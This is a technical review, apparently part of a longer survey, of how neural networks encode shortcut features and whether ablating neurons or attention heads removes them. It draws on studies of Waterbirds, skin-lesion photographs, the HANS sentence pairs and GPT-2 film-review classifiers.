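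Mean replacement is not always the more informative test either. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing a set of heads linked to reasoning with their means lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, and so did replacing a comparison set. With that choice of mean, the test barely distinguished the two sets.

### Edits limited to a range of activation

An edit can also depend on the neuron's current value. Without the resting value, *h*₁ is 1.4 or −1.4 on aligned examples and 0.2 or −0.2 on conflicting ones, so zeroing *h*₁ only when it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 changes only the conflicting examples. Their accuracy rises from 34.5% to 58.9%, while accuracy on aligned examples stays at 100%. Average accuracy is 97.9%, slightly above the 97.7% from removing the direction of *s*.

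But the network still relies on grass in every aligned photograph, so the result depends on how common those photographs are. If half of the test photographs were conflicting, average accuracy would be 79.4% with the range-limited edit and would remain 97.7% with the direction removed. The range-limited edit also requires a neuron whose value depends on whether the two features agree, which is easy to arrange in a network with two features.

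*Neurons Speak in Ranges* tested range-limited zeroing in language models, treating each number in a layer's hidden state as a neuron. For each concept, such as sports news, the method records a neuron's activations on texts about that concept. It then zeroes the neuron only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean of those recorded values. The goal was to erase one concept while preserving the others in the dataset.

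In Llama-3.2-3B, both kinds of zeroing lowered accuracy on the target news topic by about 93 points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points when the neurons were zeroed for all inputs, and by 48 when they were zeroed only within the range. In GPT-2, on a dataset with 14 categories, accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.4 and 1.5 points, respectively. Limiting the edit to the range also reduced general language ability less. When neurons were zeroed for a news topic, Llama's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 without the range limit and to 8.0 with it.

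Mean replacement did not help here. Applied to whole neurons, it raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, while zeroing raised it by 4.6 to 5.8. With the range limit, the increase was less than 0.7, partly because the edit changes fewer activations.

The experiments erased labelled topics, however, and a shortcut tied to the label is harder to erase. In the two-neuron network, applying the same rule to grass gives a range of about 0.69 to 1.99 for *h*₁, because 95% of the photographs with grass also show a cow. The range includes cows on grass, at 1.4, and excludes empty pastures, at 0.2. Using it would reduce accuracy on cows on grass from 100% to 51.3%, and no conflicting example would become correct. Like the direction, the range has to come from a comparison that separates grass from cows.

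### Compensation by other units

In a deeper network, an edit changes the inputs to later units, and the resulting changes in their outputs can hide part of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using values from other prompts. They measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer, which is the answer's score before conversion to a probability. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lowered the score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

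A smaller example shows how misleading the remaining loss can be. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small prefers "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

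Scores from the intact network can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that is inactive in the intact network can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect as an irrelevant unit. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. After zeroing a set of shortcut units, an experimenter would have to search again for units that now carry the shortcut.

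Some apparent compensation may involve no backup. Suppose the direct weight from *h*₁ to the output were 3.12 instead of 1.56, and a later neuron always subtracted 1.56*h*₁. The network's output would be the same as before. Zeroing *h*₁ would remove a direct contribution of 3.12*h*₁, but the output would change by only 1.56*h*₁ because the subtraction would also disappear. Half of the direct contribution would seem to have been replaced, although no backup neuron had become active.

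Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They treat an edit as a dose λ. At λ = 1, a unit keeps its normal value. At λ = −1, it takes its value from a matched input with the opposite label, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two. They predict that a later unit's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

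contribution = constant + γλ,

where a negative γ identifies a counterweight. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

Setting a neuron to zero is often an extreme dose on this scale. With its resting value of 3, *h*₁ is 4.4 for a cow on grass and 3.2 for an empty pasture. The midpoint is 3.8 and each value lies 0.6 from it, so setting *h*₁ to zero for the cow on grass gives a dose of −3.8/0.6, or about −6.3. Without the resting value, the dose would be −1.3. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line holds only between −1 and 1.

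Their main evidence comes from a single task. On the GPT-2 sentences about names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. Dormant backups may still account for the rest. Normalisation can also contribute, because removing a large term from the residual stream can reduce the number the network divides the stream by, which enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect in a head with no later components that could respond. In the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

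Compensation by later units helps someone repairing a classifier if it preserves correct predictions, because the units will respond the same way every time the edited network runs. But the next edit may remove those units.

### How to judge an overlap

Researchers usually look for shared units by listing the highest-scoring units for each feature and comparing the lists. The Jaccard index divides the number of units on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 units each, with 20 in common, contain 180 different units, so their Jaccard index is 20/180, or 11%, although each list shares 20% of its units with the other. Papers report both kinds of percentage, which can't be compared directly.

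Even random lists overlap. If each list contains *k* of the network's *n* units, a unit on one list has a probability of *k*/*n* of being on the other. The expected number in common is

*k* × *k*/*n* = *k*²/*n*,

which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about *k*/(2*n* − *k*). Two random lists of 100 among 10,000 units share one unit on average, and four or more about 2% of the time.

A small overlap between lists of neurons can still be far above chance. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large language models. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct, which is fair because two such lists share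 only about 6% of their neurons. But random lists of this length would have an index of 0.05%, so the overlap between domains is about sixty times the chance level.

That comparison assumes that any neuron in the network could appear on a list, but the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If two lists fall entirely within a quarter of the network, *n* is a quarter as large and the expected overlap is four times as high. Random lists used for comparison should therefore have the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones.

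Some neurons score highly on any text, which was the concern about the film-review lists from GPT-2. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then zeroed them one after another. Zeroing five neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its perplexity from about 11 to more than a million. The method picked out the same neurons for any text longer than ten tokens.

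To control for such neurons, the comparison lists should also match the real lists in activity. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, did this for models that judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. They zeroed the 0.5% of neurons whose firing frequency differed most between the two groups of speakers. Zeroing seven of 24 such sets shifted the answers more than zeroing random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the most striking case, zeroing a set reversed 88% of correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random sets.

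They then compared the eight sets with the largest effects to neurons that fired about as often and as strongly but were chosen without using the diagnosis. Six of the eight still had a larger effect. General activity might explain the effects of the other two. Activity-matched lists can also serve as a baseline for overlap. The shortcut and valid lists should share more neurons than activity-matched lists do.

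Even a well-controlled measurement of overlap does not show how much accuracy an edit will lose. When Han and colleagues replaced the top neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, despite an overlap far above chance. In the two-neuron network, ranking by response alone gives no overlap, yet almost half of all predictions become wrong when *h*₁ is set to zero. Finding the loss requires making the edit and measuring accuracy in each group.

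## Birds and skin lesions: neuron scores in image classifiers

In photographs, the shortcut and the valid feature often occupy different parts of the picture, so a researcher can mark the region that contains the shortcut and check which neurons respond to it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) did this with two datasets in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (XAI stands for explainable AI). The first was Waterbirds, for which Sagawa and colleagues pasted pictures of birds onto land and water backgrounds. The second was a set of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign photographs, but none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch on the skin near the lesion.

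| Dataset | Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| | Benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| | Malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| | Malignant, patch | 0 | 821 |

In Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures are aligned. The ISIC set is more extreme. Every training photograph with a patch is benign, so no conflicting example trains the network to rely less on the patch. A missing patch is much weaker evidence of the diagnosis, since 80% of the photographs without one are also benign. Le and colleagues tested the missing group by inserting patches into photographs of malignant lesions.

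They fine-tuned ResNet18, a pretrained convolutional network, on each dataset. It recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one. On Waterbirds, it did worst on waterbirds on land, classifying 46% of them correctly. When they trained it on data in which the background predicted the label perfectly, it still correctly classified 34% of the landbirds on water and 22% of the waterbirds on land, so it had learned something about birds.

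### The neuron spurious score

Le and colleagues scored every neuron in the last layer before the output. In a ResNet, each of these neurons is the average of one channel, the grid of activations that a filter produces as it passes over the picture.

For neuron *i* and photograph *j*, a method called GradCAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the neuron's activation. Pixels above a threshold become ones and the rest become zeros, which gives a grid *b*ᵢⱼ. A second grid, the mask *m*ⱼ, has ones where the photograph shows the shortcut: the colour patch in ISIC, the background in Waterbirds. The neuron spurious score is the share of highlighted pixels that fall on the shortcut, averaged over *N* photographs:

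*s*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ [Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*m*ⱼ / Σ *b*ᵢⱼ],

where the sums inside the brackets run over pixels. If 200 pixels are above the threshold and 150 of them lie on the patch, the photograph contributes 0.75. Le and colleagues used 50 training photographs.

The score measures which region activates a neuron, and this can differ from what the neuron detects. Le and colleagues show a low-scoring neuron whose heatmap seems to follow the edge of the patch, where it barely overlaps with the mask.

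The threshold can also hide a valid contribution. Suppose a channel's activation is 6 over the patch, 2 over a lesion of the same size and 0 elsewhere. With a threshold at half the maximum, only the patch remains in the heatmap. The photograph then contributes a full 1 to the score, although a quarter of the channel's activation comes from the lesion.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because an evenly spread heatmap gets a score equal to the fraction of the picture that the mask covers, which is small for a colour patch and large for a background. The score also doesn't account for the neuron's output weight, so a neuron can score highly but have almost no effect on the classifier's prediction.

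### Neurons that respond to both

On ISIC, ResNet18's neuron scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons below 0.2 responded mainly to the lesion, and those above 0.7 mainly to the patch. A large group in between had heatmaps that moved between lesion and patch from one photograph to the next.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, had already described the same three kinds of neuron in ResNet50, a larger network. One neuron responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch. Another responded to patches or the edges of the photograph and barely to the lesion. A third, mixed neuron responded to the centre of the lesion when the photograph contained only a lesion, but its heatmap moved to the patch when there was one.

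These are examples, with no count of how common each kind is. The neuron responds to both features, but the heatmaps may exaggerate the switch between them. Software usually scales each heatmap to its own maximum, so the lesion might activate the neuron as strongly as before and only look faint next to the patch.

*NeuronTune* (2025), which presents a method for finding last-layer neurons affected by a shortcut, similarly assumes that each neuron generally mixes shortcut and valid features. It cautions that a neuron it labels as biased may also carry valid information.

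### Zeroing the patch neurons

Le and colleagues (2025) set the output weights of all neurons scoring above 0.7 to zero. They tested this edit with the output weights otherwise unchanged, and again after refitting the weights on data with groups of equal size.

| ResNet18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% | 84% |
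| Zeroed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% | 85% |
| Refitted | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% | 84% |
| Zeroed and refitted | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% | 85% |

Zeroing raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%, or from 51% to 56% when the output weights were also refitted. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by two points, but did not fall after refitting. The gain and the loss are probably both small because the mixed neurons remain. They still supply information about lesions, so the network loses few correct predictions, but they also supply information about patches. Without refitting, a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before zeroing and by 19 points afterwards.

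Part of the gain may be unrelated to patches. In photographs without a patch, accuracy rose by two points on malignant lesions and fell by two points on benign ones, as a general shift towards "malignant" would produce. Activations in this layer of a ResNet cannot be negative, so a patch neuron usually has some activation even when there is no patch. If this activation raises the "benign" score, zeroing the neuron lowers that score in photographs with and without patches. The resting value of *h*₁ caused the same problem in the two-neuron network.

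Le and colleagues did not zero the middle group of neurons, but another of their experiments shows that removing shared parts can reduce accuracy even on images without the shortcut. They froze ResNet18's weights and learned a mask that switches individual weights off, using training data without the benign photographs that show a patch. This left no patches in the data, so keeping weights that only detect patches had no benefit during training. After masking, the patch made little difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, which was 49% without a patch and 45% with one. But accuracy without a patch had been 57% before masking.

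The weights that the mask switched off had apparently also helped to recognise malignant lesions. But some of the loss could come from pruning in general. Le and colleagues do not report a mask learned from all three training groups, which would have shown how much of the loss pruning alone causes.

Le and colleagues also tried PruSC, their earlier pruning method, which learns a mask for the whole network. It switched off 48% of ResNet18's neurons and raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 37% to 73%. The average spurious score fell from 0.40 to 0.18, so the remaining neurons responded less to patches. A learned mask can therefore improve worst-group accuracy much more than zeroing the neurons with the highest scores, but they do not report the other groups' accuracies for this test, so it is unclear whether those fell.

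### Refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting, a method by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, keeps every neuron unchanged and refits only the output weights. It fits them on a small dataset with groups of equal size, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Qiu and colleagues used the same idea in their experiment with separate subnetworks, where it left the shortcut neurons with almost no influence.

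In 2023, Le and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50. Their networks and data splits differ from those used in 2025, so the two sets of ISIC figures are not comparable.

| Dataset | Group | Before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| | Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| | Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| | Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
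| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| | Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| | Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| | Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds pictured on land rose by almost 20 points, while accuracy for the aligned groups fell by 4.0 and 1.5 points. Average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. On ISIC, accuracy for benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

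We can learn little about the shortcut from the ISIC gains. Before refitting, this network recognised malignant lesions about equally well with and without a patch, so the patch was not the reason it missed them. It more likely missed them because the training set had about 7.5 benign photographs for every malignant one. The refitting set had equal numbers of each, which makes a classifier more likely to predict "malignant". That raises accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on benign ones, regardless of how the classifier uses the patch.

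After refitting, the network recognised malignant lesions better with a patch than without one. It may have learned a new shortcut. In the balanced set, all patches on benign photographs are real and all patches on malignant ones were inserted artificially, so any visible trace of insertion would indicate that the lesion is malignant.

Refitting set 96% of the output weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues found patch neurons among those with zero weight, but this isn't enough to conclude that the method works by removing shortcut neurons. A fit that sets many weights to zero also drops neurons that duplicate others, and the balanced ISIC set had only 240 photographs.

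The 2025 study by Le and colleagues suggests that removing shortcut neurons is not the main reason worst-group accuracy improves. With ResNet18 on ISIC, refitting set 80% of the output weights to zero and raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71%, but the average spurious score of the neurons in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, while the score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. The method kept neurons that respond to the shortcut and changed how the output combines them.

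The two-neuron network shows how this can work. With output weights of 0.6 for *h*₁ and 0.8 for *h*₂, the output is

0.6(0.6*v* + 0.8*s*) + 0.8(0.8*v* − 0.6*s*) = *v*.

Both neurons still respond to grass, but the contributions from grass cancel. Setting neurons to zero cannot achieve this. Cancellation requires neurons that mix the two features in different proportions, and it may be incomplete in a real network. After refitting, heatmaps for the 2023 network still highlighted the patch in some photographs.

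### Separate positions in the same channel

A lesion and a patch lie in different places, but a last-layer neuron combines them because it is an average over the whole picture. If *A*ₚ is a channel's activation at position *p* and there are *P* positions, the neuron's activation is

*h* = (1/*P*) Σ *A*ₚ.

A channel with an activation of 6 over the patch and 2 over the lesion has the same average as a channel with those two values swapped.

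Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, examined how much mixing happens before this step. They trained a ResNet18 on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The object determines the label and the digit is the shortcut. They exchanged either the object or the digit for one from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. The share of the total change that comes from the object,

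*E*(object) / (*E*(object) + *E*(digit)),

is near 100% if only the object matters and near 0% if only the digit does.

This measure was around 50% for whole channels, so most channels carried both features. At single positions within a channel, however, it was often close to 0% or 100%. The channel responded to the digit in one place and to the object in another, and averaging merged the two responses into one number.

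Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one,

*h* = Σ *a*ₚ*A*ₚ,

in which a small attention module computes the weights *a*ₚ from the picture itself. They trained only this module and the output weights, on 1,000 pictures in which the digit did not predict the label. The object's share of the effect on the network's answer was 69.9% in the original network, 81.6% after refitting the output weights alone, and 95.2% with the attention module. A network trained on data without the shortcut reached 95.6%.

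A channel may therefore be too large a unit to edit. Setting it to zero only where the patch is would remove its response to the patch and keep its response to the lesion, but the positions would differ between photographs. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned features, also allow edits to units smaller than a channel.

The digit pictures suit this approach unusually well because the two features never overlap. On Waterbirds, accuracy on conflicting pictures rose from 67.4% to 73.3% after refitting and to 74.6% with the attention module, so most of the gain came from refitting. When the shortcut was the colour of the digit to be recognised, the two features overlapped completely and the module did no better than refitting.

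### Vision transformers

Attention heads in a vision transformer can mix features from different positions in every layer. Le and colleagues looked for signs of this mixing in ViT-B/16, which has twelve layers. The model's average spurious score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, well below the scores for ResNet18, and they found no clear group of shortcut neurons in its last layer.

The low scores do not mean that the transformer relied less on the shortcut, since it recognised only 16% of the malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 37% for ResNet18. Le and colleagues attribute the scores to heatmaps that spread over much of the picture. This makes sense for ISIC, where the patch is small. But a heatmap that covers a Waterbirds picture evenly would fall mostly on the background and score high, so the 0.14 needs another explanation.

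Refitting the output weights raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76% on ISIC and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds, while its average spurious score hardly changed. As in the convolutional network, the last layer contained enough valid information to improve accuracy without removing the neurons that respond to the shortcut.

Le and colleagues also examined the attention heads. They chose a position on a lesion and plotted which other positions each head attended to. On average, the heads attended mostly to other parts of the lesion and to skin, but in the layer they numbered 9, four of the twelve heads attended strongly to the colour patch. Such heads can copy information about the patch to the position of the lesion, where both features would be available to later layers. This evidence comes only from attention maps. Le and colleagues did not remove any heads, so it is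 unknown whether these four affect the answer or whether removing them would also remove valid knowledge.

### A few channels or the whole network

In contrast, *The Silent Majority* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do badly on conflicting examples because of a small set of neurons. The researchers trained ResNet50, whose channels they treat as neurons, on Waterbirds and ranked the channels by the size of their weights or by the gradient of the loss. Zeroing the top one, two or three channels changed accuracy by up to 12.0 points in the conflicting groups and by at most 2.2 points in the aligned ones. Replacing the channels' weights with small random numbers had a similar effect.

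You et al. measured these changes on the training pictures because their hypothesis is about memorisation. They suggest that a few channels store the rare conflicting examples, so the network gets such examples right in training but not in testing. These channels would hold exceptions to the shortcut rather than the shortcut itself, so removing them would not make the network rely less on the background.

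The accuracies before zeroing don't fit this hypothesis well. In training, the network correctly classified 69.6% of the waterbirds on land and only 47.8% of the landbirds on water, so there were many it had not memorised.

Another, simpler explanation is that conflicting examples lie closer to the decision boundary. In the two-neuron network, zeroing *h*₂ lowers accuracy only on conflicting examples, although *h*₂ contributes little to the output and stores no examples. Many channels might therefore produce the pattern that You and colleagues found. A comparison with randomly chosen channels could test this, but they report none. Their formula also takes the absolute value of each change, so the figures do not show whether a group gained or lost.

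Their other evidence comes from fine-tuning the network to produce features similar to those of a copy without the top 0.01% of its channels. Worst-group accuracy on test pictures rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. But the fine-tuned network still has all its channels, so the result does not show that deleting the top ones would help. When they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, worst-group accuracy reached only 71.3%.

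Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether a shortcut depends on one part of the network. They divided each of four networks into six blocks of layers and trained two versions side by side, one on data with the shortcut and one on clean data, where the shortcut did not predict the label. Training with the shortcut raised the error on clean test pictures. To measure how much of this extra error depended on each block, they took that block from the clean version and trained the other five on the data with the shortcut.

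No single block accounted for all of the extra error. On small photographs with a digit as a watermark, using a clean version of the most important block removed 66% of the extra error in ResNet-18 and 49% in DeiT, a vision transformer. The contributions of ResNet-18's six blocks add up to 144%, so the blocks do not act independently. In the reverse test, one block came from the version trained with the shortcut and the other five were trained on clean data. At most 5% of the extra error remained in ResNet-18.

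Refitting the last layer also did well under this method. On Waterbirds, ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% when trained on clean data and 18.2% when trained with the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer of the shortcut-trained model on clean data removed two thirds of the difference. The rest depended on earlier layers, so changing the output weights alone could not remove it.

A block contains many neurons, so these results do not rule out that a few channels in several blocks are important. You et al. also found their channels in many layers, particularly early ones. This is plausible if the channels do store examples, because *FairDropout* (2025) describes early studies that located memorisation mainly in late layers and a later one that found it at any depth.

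Differences in method can account for much of the disagreement. A channel that responds to both lesions and patches may count as mixed under a spurious score, or as a patch neuron if it responds more strongly to patches. When its activations are examined at each image position, the same channel may separate the two features cleanly. Setting it to zero may mostly affect examples near the decision boundary, and if the rest of the network can be retrained, other channels may compensate for it.

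Where a network encodes a shortcut also depends on its architecture. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's Waterbirds experiments, using clean versions of the first three blocks removed 51% of the extra error in DeiT, a transformer, but only 25% to 37% in three convolutional networks, so the shortcut depended more on early layers in DeiT. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where networks encoded a shortcut.

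The same kind of network can develop different neurons under different training settings. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked neurons in a small network during training on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, most neurons that mainly reflected the digit early in training still did at the end, but those that mainly reflected the colour often changed. Large updates, presumably from errors on examples where colour and digit conflicted, repeatedly reduced the colour neurons' reliance on colour.

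## Sentence pairs and film reviews: shared attention heads in language models

Studies of shortcuts in language models compare texts that differ only in the shortcut, or remove components and record which answers change, because text has no background region to mask. Two such studies of small transformers gave opposite results. In one, removing three attention heads linked to a shortcut made the model fail on most of the examples it had previously answered correctly despite a conflicting shortcut. In the other, switching off a few heads removed most of the shortcut's influence and barely reduced ordinary accuracy.

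### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning the second must be true if the first is. A model can do well on MNLI by predicting entailment whenever the sentences share many words.

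HANS, a test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, contains pairs for which this rule fails. "The doctor advised the president" has the same words as "The president advised the doctor" but does not entail it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran". Bhaskar and colleagues used the four kinds of these pairs on which BERT did best, with 1,000 examples of each. A model that relied on word overlap alone would score 0% on all of them, and one that guessed between "entailed" and "not entailed" would score 50%.

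The fine-tuned model was right on 83.3% of MNLI and on 86.7% of the pairs with subject and object swapped, but on 33.0% of the pairs with "if". Its MNLI accuracy levelled off early in training, and its HANS accuracy started to rise much later.

### Nine heads in every subnetwork

One explanation for the late rise is that the model contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and for a valid rule, and that training eventually favours the valid one. Qiu and colleagues described such a division in their networks trained on products of +1s and −1s. If BERT divided this way, the two subnetworks should use different attention heads.

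Bhaskar and colleagues looked for subnetworks by pruning. They gave each of BERT's 144 attention heads and each feed-forward layer a switch, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with its mean over the training data. During the search, the switches could take values between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusted the switches, but not the model's weights, to keep the predictions close to those of the full model, while a penalty pushed the share of removed components towards a target. At the end, they used a threshold to set every switch to 0 or 1. The search never removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differed only in their heads.

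Twelve runs of the search, each with half of the components removed, produced subnetworks that stayed within three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on the pairs with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped pairs and 18.0% on pairs with "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

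Nine heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, both those that partly handled conflicting pairs and those that didn't. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine the heuristic core. Twelve random subnetworks of the smaller size would share 0.00008 heads on average, but this comparison makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. All the searches started from the same trained model and were designed to preserve the same predictions, so heads that matter to those predictions would recur across subnetworks.

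The training history is better evidence against separate subnetworks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that the same nine heads were already in the subnetworks just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. They also measured the smallest subnetwork that stayed within three points of the full model. Its size hardly changed during training for MNLI, but it grew steeply for HANS as the model improved. If BERT had switched from a shortcut subnetwork to a compact valid one, the HANS subnetwork would have shrunk. BERT seems instead to have kept its early heads and added others.

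A search with a different goal can find very different subnetworks. *A Win-win Deal* (2022) looked for small, robust subnetworks of BERT and found some with nearly 100% accuracy on HANS and close to full accuracy on MNLI, even with 70% removed. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) removes biases from a fine-tuned model by masking individual weights, which are much smaller units than heads. But learning a mask is a form of training, so these results show that pruning can produce a valid classifier, not whether the original model computed its answers that way.

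### Valid reasoning that needs the shortcut's output

Four of the nine common heads attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences, which suggests that they detect word overlap. Others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the sentences. If these heads only supplied the shortcut, removing them should improve accuracy on HANS. The table gives accuracy in percent after Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads in the full model with their means.

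| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Added preposition | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| That head and two others, from layers 2 and 3 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
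| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing one head in layer 4 lowered the score on swapped pairs by 41 points and the score on MNLI by only 0.4. Removing three heads together lowered the score on swapped pairs by 83 points, more than the 76-point total from removing each separately. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core use its output to compute something more complex, so removing the core cannot make the model robust.

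The valid computation depends on these heads differently than in the two-neuron network, where *h*₁ carried both cow and grass. Here, a head might only match words, and a later step might use those matches to check who advised whom. The head would then be shared because the valid answer needs the same output that the shortcut uses.

A small example shows what removal would do. Suppose that the model's score for "entailed" is

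*m* − 2*c*,

where *m* is 1 if all the words match, and *c* is 1 if a later head finds that matching words have swapped roles. An ordinary matching pair scores 1 and a swapped pair scores −1. The later head can detect the swap only if an earlier head has paired each word with its counterpart. Without the earlier head, *c* is always 0. If the network can still establish *m* by another route, both pairs now score 1, and the model calls both entailed.

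BERT's score of 3.6% fits this example. After the three heads were removed, it labelled almost every swapped pair as entailment, so the shortcut was still operating without the check that used to override it. If those heads had been the only source of the shortcut, removing them should have stopped the model from favouring entailment for these pairs. But Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace the connections between the heads, so the order of computation remains an inference.

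Removing some of the nine common heads lowers accuracy on conflicting pairs, while removing others raises it. For example, removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the two kinds of embedded clause by 8.1 and 5.3 points, and lowered it by at most two points elsewhere. This head looks more like a separable part of a shortcut.

A second task gave similar results. The task was to classify whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and the conflicting pairs had swapped words, as in "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and "How is Melbourne better than Perth?" Eight heads appeared in all subnetworks, and five of them were also in the core for MNLI. Removing head 0 in layer 4 from BERT again reduced accuracy the most, from 14.8% to 3.3% on conflicting pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have matched words before fine-tuning, which would make them features inherited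 from pretraining.

In RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, removing the most important of eleven common heads lowered accuracy by 19 points on the pairs with a preposition but did not lower it on MNLI. In GPT-2, removing some of the common heads lowered accuracy on the pairs with "if" by up to 13 points, and removing others raised it by up to 10. All these models are small by current standards, and Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution in applying the results to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

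### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, added a shortcut to film reviews and controlled how often it occurred. They shortened the reviews to two sentences and replaced actors' names in a small share of the training set, so that one chosen name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

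The models learned the shortcut from few examples. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "positive" name into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%, and putting the "negative" name into positive reviews lowered it from 84.1% to 54.3%. These are averages over four models with different pairs of names. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified nearly all reviews whose sentiment conflicted with the name. Accuracy on these conflicting reviews fell by four points even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a name and the name matched the correct label in 80% of them.

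Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching, to find the components involved. They took the replacement values from the same review with a neutral name of equal length. Path patching also controls which later components receive the replacement value, so it can separate a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components.

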